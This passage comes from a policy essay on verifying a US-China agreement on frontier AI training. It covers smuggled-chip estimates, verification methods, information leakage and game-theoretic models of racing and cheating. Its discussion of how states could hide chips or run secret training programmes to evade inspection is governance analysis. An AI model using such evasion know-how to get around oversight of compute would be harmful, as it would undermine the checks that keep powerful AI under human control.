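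Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. On the export side, indictments and press investigations described almost 300,000 H100-equivalents as missing or diverted. Epoch AI adjusted this figure for false allegations and undetected smuggling, assuming that roughly a quarter of smuggling comes to light, and reached a median of 530,000. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the likely number of grey-market sellers by the volume each might handle, which gave 700,000. It then combined the two estimates.

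The assumption about detection matters most. Epoch AI based it partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considers values from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. An earlier ChinaTalk estimate of 452,000 falls well inside Epoch AI's estimated range, but both drew on the same 2024 study by the Center for a New American Security, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent.

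Selling these chips is legal inside China, so Beijing could declare them without admitting a breach of its own law. But Washington would learn which customers had the chips and perhaps who had supplied them. C4ADS (2026), an American organisation that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, and that most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. A full declaration would give American officials the same kind of information about hundreds of thousands of chips.

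China could leave the smuggled chips off its list, but it would then be violating the agreement from the start. American analysts might not be able to prove the omission. If China has about 1.3 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories, adding Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips gives a true total between 1.6 and 2.9 million. Declarations of 1.7 million and 2.8 million would both be believable, though the difference between them is more than 13 times the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger.

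Even a supplier with its own sales records can have trouble finding chips. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, describes Nvidia's late-2025 audit of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out computing. Megaspeed had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses. Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Nvidia told American officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Treaty inspectors would have to count more chips, in a country whose government has more reason to hide them.

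Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, but an inspector could not use it to determine which building to visit.

Some of the chips that Chinese companies use are outside China. These companies can generally rent restricted chips in Southeast Asia legally if neither the chips' owner nor its parent company has its headquarters in China. Grunewald thinks rented and smuggled chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. A treaty that covered only sites on each party's soil would miss the chips rented abroad. Covering them would require Malaysia or Thailand to admit inspectors under an agreement between two other countries.

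Washington could make an honest declaration less risky by promising not to use it to enforce export controls, though such an amnesty would reward the smugglers' customers. It could also accept totals for each site without serial numbers. But inspectors need serial numbers, or something like them, to be sure that a host is not showing them the same chips at two sites.

Chinese officials would also have reason to doubt the promise, because some of the tools for verifying a treaty could also enforce American export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines ways to check where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. Avellar and Grunewald expect these methods to be ready in about a year and say they could also help monitor future international agreements. Washington could then use one system efficiently for both purposes. Beijing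 might see the treaty as letting American inspectors police American sanctions inside China. China would have no equivalent power over the United States, because American data centres do not depend on Chinese chips.

### Secrets and weaknesses

American officials would mostly fear inspectors learning about training methods and unreleased models, because that knowledge could help China catch up sooner. Chinese officials would have more to fear from inspectors learning the extent of China's shortages. If inspectors found out how much foreign memory Huawei had left, or how many of its chips failed in use, the United States could aim its export controls at the scarcest part.

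These losses are hard to compare. An American company cannot take back a method once Chinese engineers understand it, but methods in this field become outdated quickly. Knowledge of a bottleneck is useful to a rival only while the bottleneck lasts, and China's memory shortage may last for years. Inspectors who spent the same number of hours in the same kinds of room could seriously harm both countries, and neither government would know whether it had lost more than the other.

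Both countries have secrets to protect. Chinese engineers have learned to train good models with much less compute, and American companies would like to know how. Some American laboratories may have poor security that an inspector could notice and a spy could use. Limiting inspectors to counting chips would protect methods in both countries, but it would do little to ease China's main worry, because its weakness is the number and type of chips it has.

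### Two features of a technology

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) offers a way to judge how hard a technology is to inspect before asking who is ahead. Almost every technology has both military and civilian uses, and the paper argues that two features of a technology determine how much trouble this causes for arms control.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on a technology's physical properties, whether the two uses require different development work, how and where governments deploy them, and how fast one can become the other. The harder the two uses are to tell apart, the more monitoring an agreement needs. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. An inspector checking a widely used technology may also learn about the many other things around it.

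| | Used for a few purposes | Used almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to distinguish | Few obstacles: long-range missiles after 1970 | Inspectors may see too much: battleships, INF missiles |
| Military use hard to distinguish | Cheating is hard to see, but inspection is tolerable: nuclear material | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, drones, satellites after 1970 |

Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 military technologies, some of which changed category over time. Five cases fell in the dead zone, and the only agreement covering any of them was the Biological Weapons Convention, which had major verification problems. Nuclear plants were also hard to tell from weapons plants, but states let inspectors in because someone visiting a power station learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

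Their account suggests that changes in Soviet rockets may also help explain why the missile freeze failed in 1964 and SALT succeeded, along with the growth in Soviet missile numbers and the arrival of better satellites. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched satellites and missiles with the same rockets from the same sites, so the United States wanted to inspect both. By the end of the decade, Soviet missiles were in buried silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. American analysts could tell them apart, and negotiators stopped asking for inspectors.

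The late 1980s provide better evidence that rough parity was clearly not enough to secure an agreement. Between 1987 and 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on intrusive inspections for missiles but failed to agree on a ban on anti-satellite weapons, even though the nuclear balance and most of the leaders were the same in both sets of talks. Many satellites and spacecraft could serve as weapons, and American officials thought inspecting them would reveal too much about both military and civilian systems. The United States was also planning missile defences in space, which gave it another motive to keep its options open.

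Vaynman and Volpe accept that parity may be essential before states will consider limits, but they expect talks on technologies in the dead zone to fail even between equals that both want a deal. They put AI in that zone and predict "insurmountable challenges" for attempts to control it. AI was not one of their 24 cases, because they left out technologies that only improve other weapons, so their forecast extends the theory beyond the cases they studied. It also concerns military AI systems more than the data centers where companies train models.

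Data centres are harder to classify as military or commercial. Satellites can find the buildings, but the military and commercial models inside them use the same chips and much the same engineering, and an operator can switch from one to the other by loading different software. Judged by how quickly it can be converted, AI compute is among the least distinguishable technologies.

However, a treaty can cover AI work whether or not it is military. Daley's imagined agreement covers any training run above a set size, whoever it is for. An inspector would have to distinguish a large training run from other uses of the same chips, which is difficult but does not require knowing what the model will do. A rule about the size of runs is therefore easier to verify than a rule against military AI, even at the same data centre.

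Civilian and military uses of AI computing are highly integrated in both countries. Daley notes that one cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector looking for a banned training run could also learn how quickly a state can assemble computing power in an emergency and which sites support its armed forces.

The history of rockets suggests that governments can change this. If the United States and China agreed to do frontier training only at dedicated sites, with ordinary customers and military work elsewhere, those sites would be more like uranium plants, which are hard to understand from outside but safe enough to open to inspectors. This separation would be expensive for companies that now move chips between training and customers from week to week. It would also make the sites easier to sabotage, so a government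 might refuse for reasons unrelated to inspection.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting behaviour instead of capabilities when a technology falls in the dead zone. A ban on attacking power grids with AI, for example, would need no inspectors in data centres. But a government learns of a violation only after the harm, so such limits are a poor safeguard against a decisive lead.

### How monitoring turns into spying

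Better monitoring technology might seem to solve the problem by letting inspectors see more of what they need and less of everything else. Vaynman had asked in a talk, which the Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control* describes, whether new technologies would help in this way or increase the threat to each state's security. Daley argues that in AI they could do both at once, in a loop:

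1. A government fears that its rival will draw conclusions about other matters from monitoring data, so it restricts the data.
2. The restriction leaves its rival less sure that it is complying.
3. The rival uses better analysis, often AI, to get more out of what it receives. This helps to detect cheating, but also makes it harder to say what else the data might give away.
4. The inspected government plans for the worst case and restricts access further.
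5. Domestic opponents of the agreement cite the remaining doubt and demand stricter checks, which revive the original fear.

Records that look harmless individually can reveal a lot when combined. Suppose each declared site reported once a week whether it had run a training job above the threshold. Forty American sites would produce 2,080 yes-or-no answers a year, and ten Chinese sites would produce 520. An analyst might work out from the pattern how often a laboratory starts a major run, and use satellite pictures, job advertisements and power consumption to work out when its next model was due. A rival could also store the answers and study them years later with better AI.

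The loop is likely to affect the two countries unequally. If American AI is better at this kind of analysis, the United States will learn more from the same amount of data, so even equal reporting would favour it. But American companies publish more about their finances and plans, which gives Chinese analysts more to combine with the reports. Which effect is larger would depend on the data.

Daley's proposed remedy is "filterability". A monitoring system is filterable if engineers can separate the answer to the treaty question from everything else, and if the inspected party can check for itself what the system collected, kept and passed on. The X-ray scanner that inspectors used under the INF Treaty was a simple example. For AI, Daley wants a technical body to state in advance what each tool could reveal, test it against repeated questions and combinations with other data, and limit how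 long anyone keeps the results.

Daley is cautious about how far such filtering can go. Recent work has measured and reduced leaks in six small verification tasks, but nobody has shown that the methods would hold up against a determined state. Filters also can't control what a government learns from its own spies and satellites. A single yearly answer covering the whole country would leak almost nothing, but by then a company could have trained a banned model and copied it, and Daley points out that a warning would come too late to prevent either.

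Filtering the information that leaves an inspected facility would narrow the inequality between American and Chinese secrets more than any quota could, because information that stays inside cannot favour either side. It would help least with smuggled chips, because the number of chips China has is both what inspectors would need to verify and what China may want to hide.

### People, proofs and hardware

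Shih and colleagues group methods for verifying claims about frontier AI into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches, which they treat as complementary. Judging by their names, the first relies on people, the second on mathematics, and the third on chips and the equipment around them.

Oversight includes inspectors, auditors, interviews and protection for whistleblowers. It is the most mature approach, since both countries already have some form of audit or reporting and governments know how to send people to a site. It also leaves the most inequality in place. A person who sees enough of a laboratory to judge its training methods can remember them, so the country with more secrets loses more. Whistleblowers would probably reveal more about American companies than about Chinese ones, because an engineer in China who reported a violation to foreign inspectors would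 take a much greater risk. Managed access, in which the host covers unrelated equipment, would protect trade secrets but leave inspectors with less evidence.

Cryptographic proofs offer the best hope of making equal rules equal in effect. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes how they work. One party runs an agreed program on its private data and shows the other only the result, along with a way to confirm that the right program and data were used. The United States and China could in theory check each other this way without giving up their secrets. The idea also has support in China, where Dong Ting argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that modern cryptography can prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data.

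Such proofs are currently too slow for the largest models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that full proofs can take hundreds of seconds per query for a model with billions of parameters. At 300 seconds each, a service that answered a million queries a day would need about 3,500 machines producing proofs around the clock, and the best models are far larger than those in this example. The paper proposes checking samples instead, which takes much less computation and gives statistical confidence rather than certainty. That might be enough for a treaty, since START inspectors also worked from samples.

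Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes between showing that chips are used only for inference, meaning running approved models, and showing that training stays within agreed limits. The first is arguably easier and would support a complete pause in training, while the second would let some training continue. A pause would keep China behind, so China might reject the arrangement that is easiest to verify.

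A proof also covers only the chips connected to it. If China did not declare 500,000 H100-equivalents, the agreement could fail even if every proof about the remaining chips were flawless. An undeclared cluster at an American company could have the same effect, though investors, local officials and journalists would make it harder to hide.

The infrastructure-based approach tries to deal with this by monitoring hardware through security features in chips, devices attached to them, or records of traffic into and out of a cluster. Scher and colleagues, who want to stop the race to superintelligence, rely heavily on tracking chips, which would require a nearly complete count in both countries. That count would eventually have to reveal the smuggled chips, so this approach would be the most demanding for China.

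Who made the equipment also matters. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Nvidia's recent chips can already protect and verify low-sensitivity computations, but the most sensitive work would need serious investment in secure data centres. China would have little reason to trust a security feature designed by a US company, and the United States would not trust one designed by Huawei. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a cluster's traffic without relying on a processor that both sides trust. This yields raw evidence of what the chips did, but another tool must still show that the work matched the operator's description and was allowed.

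| Approach | What it does about unequal exposure | What it leaves unequal | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Managed access hides some unrelated secrets | What inspectors remember, and how safely staff can talk | Usable now, but weak without tools |
| Proof | Could protect both sides' models and methods | Undeclared chips | Works on small models or samples |
| Infrastructure | Could cover both sides' chips by one method | China's smuggled chips, and trust in the maker | Parts exist, no complete system |

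Opinions differ on how long the missing tools will take to develop. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* finds that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances, and could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. It deliberately uses pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, which makes its conclusion more persuasive. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the tools are not ready to deploy. A treaty that paused training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites.

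Both judgements can be true, and together they suggest that the first agreement would be a shutdown. That is the simplest thing to verify, because inspectors can tell whether a building is drawing power much more easily than they can tell what its chips are computing. But the United States would have to switch off about seven times as much compute as China. An agreement that let both countries keep working would be easier for Washington to accept, but it requires proofs and hardware that nobody has finished.

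Joint tests could begin before that. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) argues that research on verification may be especially suitable for rivals to share. Daley wants AI to follow, in much shorter cycles, the example of the international scientists who tested ways to detect nuclear explosions for two decades before the 1996 test-ban treaty used their work. One useful trial would put the same monitoring tools on a small Nvidia cluster and a small Huawei cluster, then let each country's analysts learn as much as they could from the other's records. If both sides could spot a banned run but learned little else, equal rights would have a technical basis. If American analysts learned far more than Chinese ones, China would have good grounds to reject the tools even under identical rules.

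## How a perceived lead changes willingness to be inspected

Joint trials could show each government what inspectors would learn, but not whether the agreement was worth having. That depends partly on which country each government thinks is ahead in frontier AI.

### Refusing limits and refusing inspection

A government can object to an agreement's limits, to the inspectors who check them, or to both. SALT I limited missiles without using inspectors, while Open Skies would have sent aircraft over both countries without setting any limits. In 1964 the Soviet Union objected both to a freeze that would have left it behind and to the inspections that came with it.

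A lead affects a country's objections to limits more directly than its objections to inspection. Limits change who is likely to win, so a leading country loses from a limit that lets its rival catch up, and a trailing country loses from one that keeps everyone in place. The harm from inspection depends on what a government has to hide, though rank also matters because a stronger rival can do more with what it learns.

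A government's refusal alone rarely shows whether it objects to the limits or to inspection, since a government that dislikes the limits can blame inspection. One way to find out is to offer the same limits with lighter inspection. The 1963 test ban came close to such an offer. The Soviet Union signed once the ban covered only tests that remote sensors could detect, which suggests that inspection had been a large part of its objection.

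### When a monitored deal is worth accepting

Suppose two countries are racing to build a very powerful AI system, and each is considering a deal that would slow both and let inspectors check. For either government, let *V* be the value of winning and *C* the cost of a catastrophe, such as losing control of the system. If the race continues, the government has a chance *p* of winning, and there is a chance *r* of catastrophe. Under the deal these become *q* and *s*. Let *d* be the cost of disclosure, meaning the harm from whatever inspectors learn beyond compliance. Racing is worth *pV* − *rC* and the deal is worth *qV* − *sC* − *d*, so the government should accept if

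(*r* − *s*)*C* > (*p* − *q*)*V* + *d*.

The left side is the gain in safety, and the right side is the loss in the government's chances of winning plus the harm from disclosure.

Suppose *V* is 100, *C* is 200, *r* is 0.10 and *s* is 0.04, and the deal leaves the two countries with equal chances, so *q* is 0.5. The gain in safety is then (0.10 − 0.04) × 200, or 12.

| Position | *p* | *d* | Right side | Decision |
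|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near parity | 0.55 | 3 | 5 + 3 = 8 | Accepts |
| Large lead | 0.80 | 3 | 30 + 3 = 33 | Refuses |
| Trailing | 0.20 | *d* | −30 + *d* | Accepts unless *d* exceeds 42 |

If winning is worth 100 and disclosure means a loss of 3, a leader accepts inspection only if it puts its chance of winning below 59 per cent. A leader that puts its chance at 80 per cent would accept the same deal only if it valued the loss from a catastrophe at more than 550, five and a half times the value of winning. This is why people who expect superintelligence to end humanity, such as Scher and colleagues, worry less about who is ahead.

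Negotiators could also offer a deal that leaves one country ahead. The leader in the table would sign any deal that gave it more than a 71 per cent chance of winning. If the follower's disclosure cost were also 3, the follower would accept any chance above 11 per cent, which would leave the leader with up to 89. Deals that give the leader between 71 and 89 per cent are therefore in the bargaining range, the set of agreements that both sides prefer to no agreement.

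Disclosure narrows this range, whereas a larger lead only shifts it. Each country gains 12 in safety, so no deal is possible once their combined losses from disclosure exceed 24. If the follower lost 25, for example, it would need more than a 33 per cent chance of winning, while the leader would still insist on more than 71 per cent, so no deal would satisfy both.

In this calculation, agreement therefore does not require parity if negotiators can write unequal terms, but they may not be able to. The Jackson amendment shows how the Senate might react to such terms, and Goldstein and Salib think China will not accept permanent second place. If the only politically possible deals are ones that leave the two countries level, a large lead does prevent agreement.

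### Doubt, cheating and side payments

These figures assume that the two governments agree on the odds. Suppose American officials put their country's chance of winning at 80 per cent and Chinese officials put theirs at 40. The Americans would demand more than 71 per cent and the Chinese more than 31. Those demands add up to more than 100 per cent, so there would be no deal even though both would be safer with one. With disclosure costs of 3 each, the bargaining range disappears once the two estimates add up to more than 118 per cent. Inspection might bring the estimates closer together, but the governments would have to agree to it first. Doubt can also help, because a government that has no idea whether it leads should put its chances near even.

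Distrust can easily prevent a deal between equals. Suppose the country near parity sees a 20 per cent chance that its rival will cheat undetected. It expects such cheating to cut its chance of winning to 0.2 and return the risk of catastrophe to 0.10. Its expected chance of winning under the deal then falls from 0.5 to 0.44. The gain in safety drops from 12 to 9.6 and the right side rises from 8 to 14, so it refuses. It would accept only if it put the chance of such cheating below about 10 per cent. Closer inspection would lower that chance but raise *d*.

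A leader can also offer a follower benefits in return for accepting inspection. In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager model a bargain like the one in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that gave up the bomb received help with civilian nuclear power. The follower stops pursuing one kind of technology, and the leader shares discoveries in others. This can work where cash would not, because a leader that was far enough ahead would have little reason to keep paying, while a follower that has received useful knowledge can still threaten to resume the race. But when coming first is very valuable, the bargain works only if the gap is neither too large nor too small.

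Access to American chips would be the obvious incentive to offer China. Delivering chips to China would preserve its ability to threaten to resume racing, as sharing knowledge does, but the United States could not take them back if China cheated. Renting China the use of chips in other countries would not preserve that ability, because Washington could cut off access at any time. Amodei's plan to keep export controls in place throughout any talks would rule out both offers.

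### When knowing a rival's position makes a race safer

Inspectors tell each government where its rival stands, which can change how that government behaves even without any limits. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this effect. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins. The probability that its AI works equals the level of safety it chose, and if the AI fails, it causes a disaster for everyone.

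The teams also differ from ordinary competitors in how much they mind losing. *Racing to the Precipice* calls this enmity, *e*. It runs from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If all capabilities are public, the leading team chooses a safety level of *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where *Δ* is its lead over the second team. With an enmity of 1, it takes a 70 per cent risk of disaster if its lead is 0.3 and no risk if its lead is 1 or more. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the largest risks.

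The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | All are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the first row, the teams are bitter rivals and differences in skill matter a lot. Telling them each other's capabilities raises the risk because they may learn they are close. In the second row, they are less hostile and skill matters less, and the same information lowers the risk. Complete ignorance is always safest, but it is not an option for a government that already knows how good its own AI is.

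The assumption that the higher score always wins is a strong one, since research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed it for a race between two states. If *k*<sub>1</sub> and *k*<sub>2</sub> are the two scores, the first state wins with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*m*(*k*<sub>1</sub> − *k*<sub>2</sub>)</sup>).

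Here e is the mathematical constant, not enmity. The number *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning if *m* is 1 and 88 per cent if *m* is 10.

When states learn each other's positions in a race, they may compete less if they are far apart, or cut back on safety if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive. In the case they plot, with high enmity, public knowledge of positions becomes the more dangerous condition once decisiveness (*m*) passes about 6. At lower values, luck matters more, so a state gains little by cutting safety, even against a close rival.

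Openness about capabilities is therefore safer while nobody knows which research will work, and more dangerous if AI progress becomes predictable and a few months' lead decides the outcome. Daley similarly thinks that disclosure can either reassure or destabilise, depending on how decisive the race seems to states. However, neither model includes the option of agreeing on limits. An inspection agreement that also capped training would restrict what a government could do after learning that its rival was close.

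Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to illustrate the danger of secrecy. In October 1957 Khrushchev declared that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds by 1959. In 1961 American officials learned that the Soviet Union had only four intercontinental missiles, when the United States had 40. They argue that the United States built so many missiles because it thought it was behind. But it had more than 1,000 by 1965, so most of the build-up came after it knew it was ahead, even if officials had planned some of it earlier.

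*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some direct evidence that people take more risks when they are behind. Participants in a game chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Participants also responded to what their opponent had just done. Governments may behave differently, because they have advisers and far more at stake. Still, Rendall and colleagues fear that officials who found it unacceptable to lag behind a rival might tolerate a risk of more than 10 per cent of losing control of AI.

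*Safety Not Guaranteed* adds that a follower's behaviour depends on its hostility and ability. In its model, a follower that is only moderately hostile or not very capable uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. China is much more capable than that, so the result gives limited reassurance.

### Why equals may need more inspection

In the acceptance calculation, countries near parity sign most easily. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It models two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, and assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends on the gap between the states, the winner's advantage, the severity of a catastrophe and how uncertain the technology is. If both states think a catastrophe would be severe enough, both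 pause. Over a range of lower severity, each would pause if it trusted the other to do so.

When the two states are nearly even, both race unless they greatly fear catastrophe, because that is when cutting corners is most likely to change who wins. When the gap is larger, a leader confident of winning may pause on its own while the follower races to overtake it. Uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes pausing more attractive, since neither side can be sure that racing would succeed.

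The two results are consistent because one concerns the decision to sign an agreement and the other the decision to cheat on it. Evenly matched countries are more willing to sign an equal deal because neither gives up much, but they are also more tempted to cheat because a small secret advance could decide the race. If they do reach an agreement, they may therefore need more inspection than unequal countries would.

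Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, estimates how much more. In Gan's main example, both countries pause and the follower is six months behind. If it cheated, it would take 12 months to catch the halted leader, because most of its progress comes from learning what the leader has done, and that source dries up as the gap closes. The leader therefore has up to 12 months to discover the cheating and restart its own work. If inspectors find a secret programme at a rate of *f* times a month and the leader has *w* months to respond, the chance of catching it in time is

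1 − e<sup>−*fw*</sup>.

Gan assigns a value of 2.5 to cooperation, 3.2 to a successful secret advance and 1.0 to an open race. With these payoffs, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 per cent. Inspectors can therefore deter cheating without being nearly certain to detect it.

If the follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterrence takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If the two countries are also equal in capability, any secret advance immediately puts the cheating country ahead. At Gan's baseline cost of monitoring, an agreement between equals works only if a decisive advantage would require a lead of about seven months or more.

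Gan chose these payoffs for illustration, and they include the money and effort that monitoring takes but not the secrets it reveals. Still, the result is a serious objection to the idea that parity is simply good for inspection. China's shortage of chips gives the United States more time to respond to Chinese cheating.

Great danger can also weaken an agreement, although it makes restraint more valuable. In a scenario where a full race has an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, Gan finds that a leader who catches the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than resume racing. The leader's threat to resume becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made racing less dangerous.

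Hidden models make restraint harder as well. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that can race or slow down while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Both race when the risk is low and slow to a safe pace when it is high. At intermediate risk, either can happen, depending on what each company expects of the other. A leader may pause while its rival catches up, but if safety research is too far behind, waiting is not worthwhile and the leader keeps racing.

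A company that sees its rival's model only after a delay may respond too late. Fudenberg and Koh find that, at moderate levels of risk, joint restraint lasts only if the delay is below a certain length, because a longer one lets a cheat build a bigger lead before its rival responds. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China. The delay was more than three months for Mythos Preview, so inspectors who could test unreleased models might shorten it considerably. But they would also see what American companies most want to hide.

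### Why the leader once offered inspection

Under the acceptance calculation, a leader should refuse an inspection deal and a follower should welcome it. The opposite seems to have happened in the early Cold War, when the United States was ahead but offered inspection under the Baruch Plan and Open Skies, and the Soviet Union refused. The Soviet Union could have refused because disclosure would have done it great harm, but the terms on offer may explain the refusal just as well.

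The follower in the table would put up with a disclosure cost of 42 because the deal would raise its chance of winning from 20 to 50 per cent. No American offer of the period was that generous. Keeping the same invented numbers and changing only the deal gives these limits:

| Kind of deal | Follower's chance of winning | Gain in safety | Highest disclosure cost it would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
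| Both end up level | 0.50 | 12 | 42 |
| Freeze at present strength, as in 1964 | 0.20 | 12 | 12 |
| Leader disarms last, as in the Baruch Plan | 0.15 | 12 | 7 |
| Inspection without limits, as in Open Skies | 0.20 | 2 | 2 |

A follower could reasonably have refused the last three deals even if its secrets were not unusually damaging. The leader could offer them because it would have kept its lead under their terms. Washington was also confident, at least some of the time, that Moscow would refuse.

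Disclosure probably was more harmful to the Soviet Union than to the United States. As Coe and Vaynman argue, inspectors threaten a secretive state more than one where a free press already reports on military affairs and civilian companies own the relevant sites. In a 1959 disarmament proposal at the United Nations, the Soviet Union accepted that inspection was necessary but said it would reveal information harmful to security. Moscow had another reason to keep inspectors out, because Khrushchev had boasted about Soviet missiles and inspectors would have found very few.

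The evidence that Soviet leaders' decisions were shaped by the harm they expected from disclosure is good for the INF talks and fairly good for the test-ban talks. The terms of the Baruch Plan and the 1964 freeze could explain on their own why the Soviets refused them. Expected harm from disclosure therefore explains part of the Cold War pattern, and one-sided offers explain much of the rest.

### What this predicts for China

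China trails in frontier AI, so it should welcome limits that let it catch up and resist limits that keep it behind. How much disclosure would hurt it depends on what inspectors want to see. Joint tests of models that anyone can already download would reveal little, while a chip count would expose smuggling and shortages. If disclosure is the main obstacle, Beijing should accept joint testing long before it accepts a full count of its chips, even in an agreement whose limits favour it.

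As China catches up, its rank and the harm it would suffer from disclosure can change its willingness to be inspected in opposite directions. If its chance of winning rises from 20 to 45 per cent, it gains less from a deal that leaves both sides level. On rank alone, it should then become less willing, and the most harm from disclosure it would accept falls from 42 to 17. But if it also replaces smuggled chips with its own and solves its memory shortage, the harm from disclosure might fall from 45 to 10. China would then accept inspection when nearly level, having refused it when far behind.

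If China became more willing to be inspected because it had less to hide, an observer might wrongly credit parity. Parity and having less to hide often come together, as they may have in the Soviet Union. Their effects would be easier to separate if China secured its chip supply while its models stayed well behind, or caught up in models while still relying on smuggled chips. Greater willingness to be inspected would suggest in the first case that having less to hide was the cause, and in the second that parity was.

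The United States is also less likely to offer inspection than it was in 1955, when it was more open than the Soviet Union. In frontier AI, China publishes more than the United States does. An American government that thinks it is ahead has two reasons to refuse an agreement, because limits would reduce its lead and inspectors might help China close the rest of the gap. It could still offer inspection of chips alone, which would reveal less about American methods and more about China's weaknesses. China would have good reason to see that as another one-sided offer.

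### Bargaining before the lead fades

A leader that expects its rival to catch up has a reason to negotiate early, because it can now offer restraint that the follower cannot match and will have less to offer in a few years. The United States led in missile numbers when it proposed the 1964 freeze, but by 1972 it accepted lower missile ceilings than the Soviet Union's in SALT I.

The same history shows why an early deal may fail. Moscow refused the 1964 freeze partly because it could do better by waiting. Suppose both governments expect the leader's chance of winning to fall from 80 to 60 per cent over three years. With disclosure costs of 3 each, a deal today would leave the leader with between 71 and 89 per cent, and a deal in three years with between 51 and 69. The follower should therefore wait, unless three more years of racing would be very dangerous or the leader can slow the follower's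 rise. To get a deal now, the leader would have to offer better terms than its present position requires.

The time a lead provides can also fall without the lead appearing to shrink. In Gan's example, compute keeps growing while both countries pause. The gap between their models stays the same, but a secret programme that starts later has more chips, so the time the follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. After about 19 months, the two countries can no longer sustain the agreement because the monitoring costs more than they gain from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to about 32 months, and a verified promise by the follower to do as much safety research as the leader extends it to about 25. Waiting for better inspection tools may therefore make a longer agreement possible, but a government that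 waits for a larger visible lead may overestimate how much time that lead provides.

The reply to this argument is that a leader will not expect its lead to shrink. Amodei and the American officials whom Mazarr describes think the United States can stay ahead, and the figures for new chips support that view. A government that expects its chance of winning to rise from 80 to 90 per cent should wait before accepting inspection, for the same reason that a follower that expects to gain ground should.

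Such a government might also think it can gain time more easily by holding the follower back than by negotiating with it. Gan estimates that halving the rate at which a follower absorbs the leader's discoveries would add 2.9 months to the 12 it needs to catch up, and that slowing the follower's own research by a quarter would add 1.5 months. These gains would help a leader that wants a short pause, but they fall far short of the many years that Lifland thinks a safe slowdown would take. The estimates don't include what the measures would cost or whether they would work.

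Even a country that privately expects to lose its lead may not want to show it. If an American president announced that the country should bargain while it still led, Beijing would have a reason to wait. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that governments also fear seeming too eager for an agreement, because the other side may then demand concessions in unrelated disputes. He also thinks the great powers have seen too little danger in failing to agree.

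The size of the lag over the next year or two would be good evidence of who is right. If it grew towards the nine months Ahmed expects, despite China's efforts to build its own chips, American officials would have grounds for waiting. If it stayed below six months under tighter controls, they would have a stronger reason to settle early. Governments sometimes recognise that an advantage is slipping, as Melvin Laird did when the Senate nearly refused to pay for American missile defences.

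## What Washington and Beijing have agreed to reveal so far

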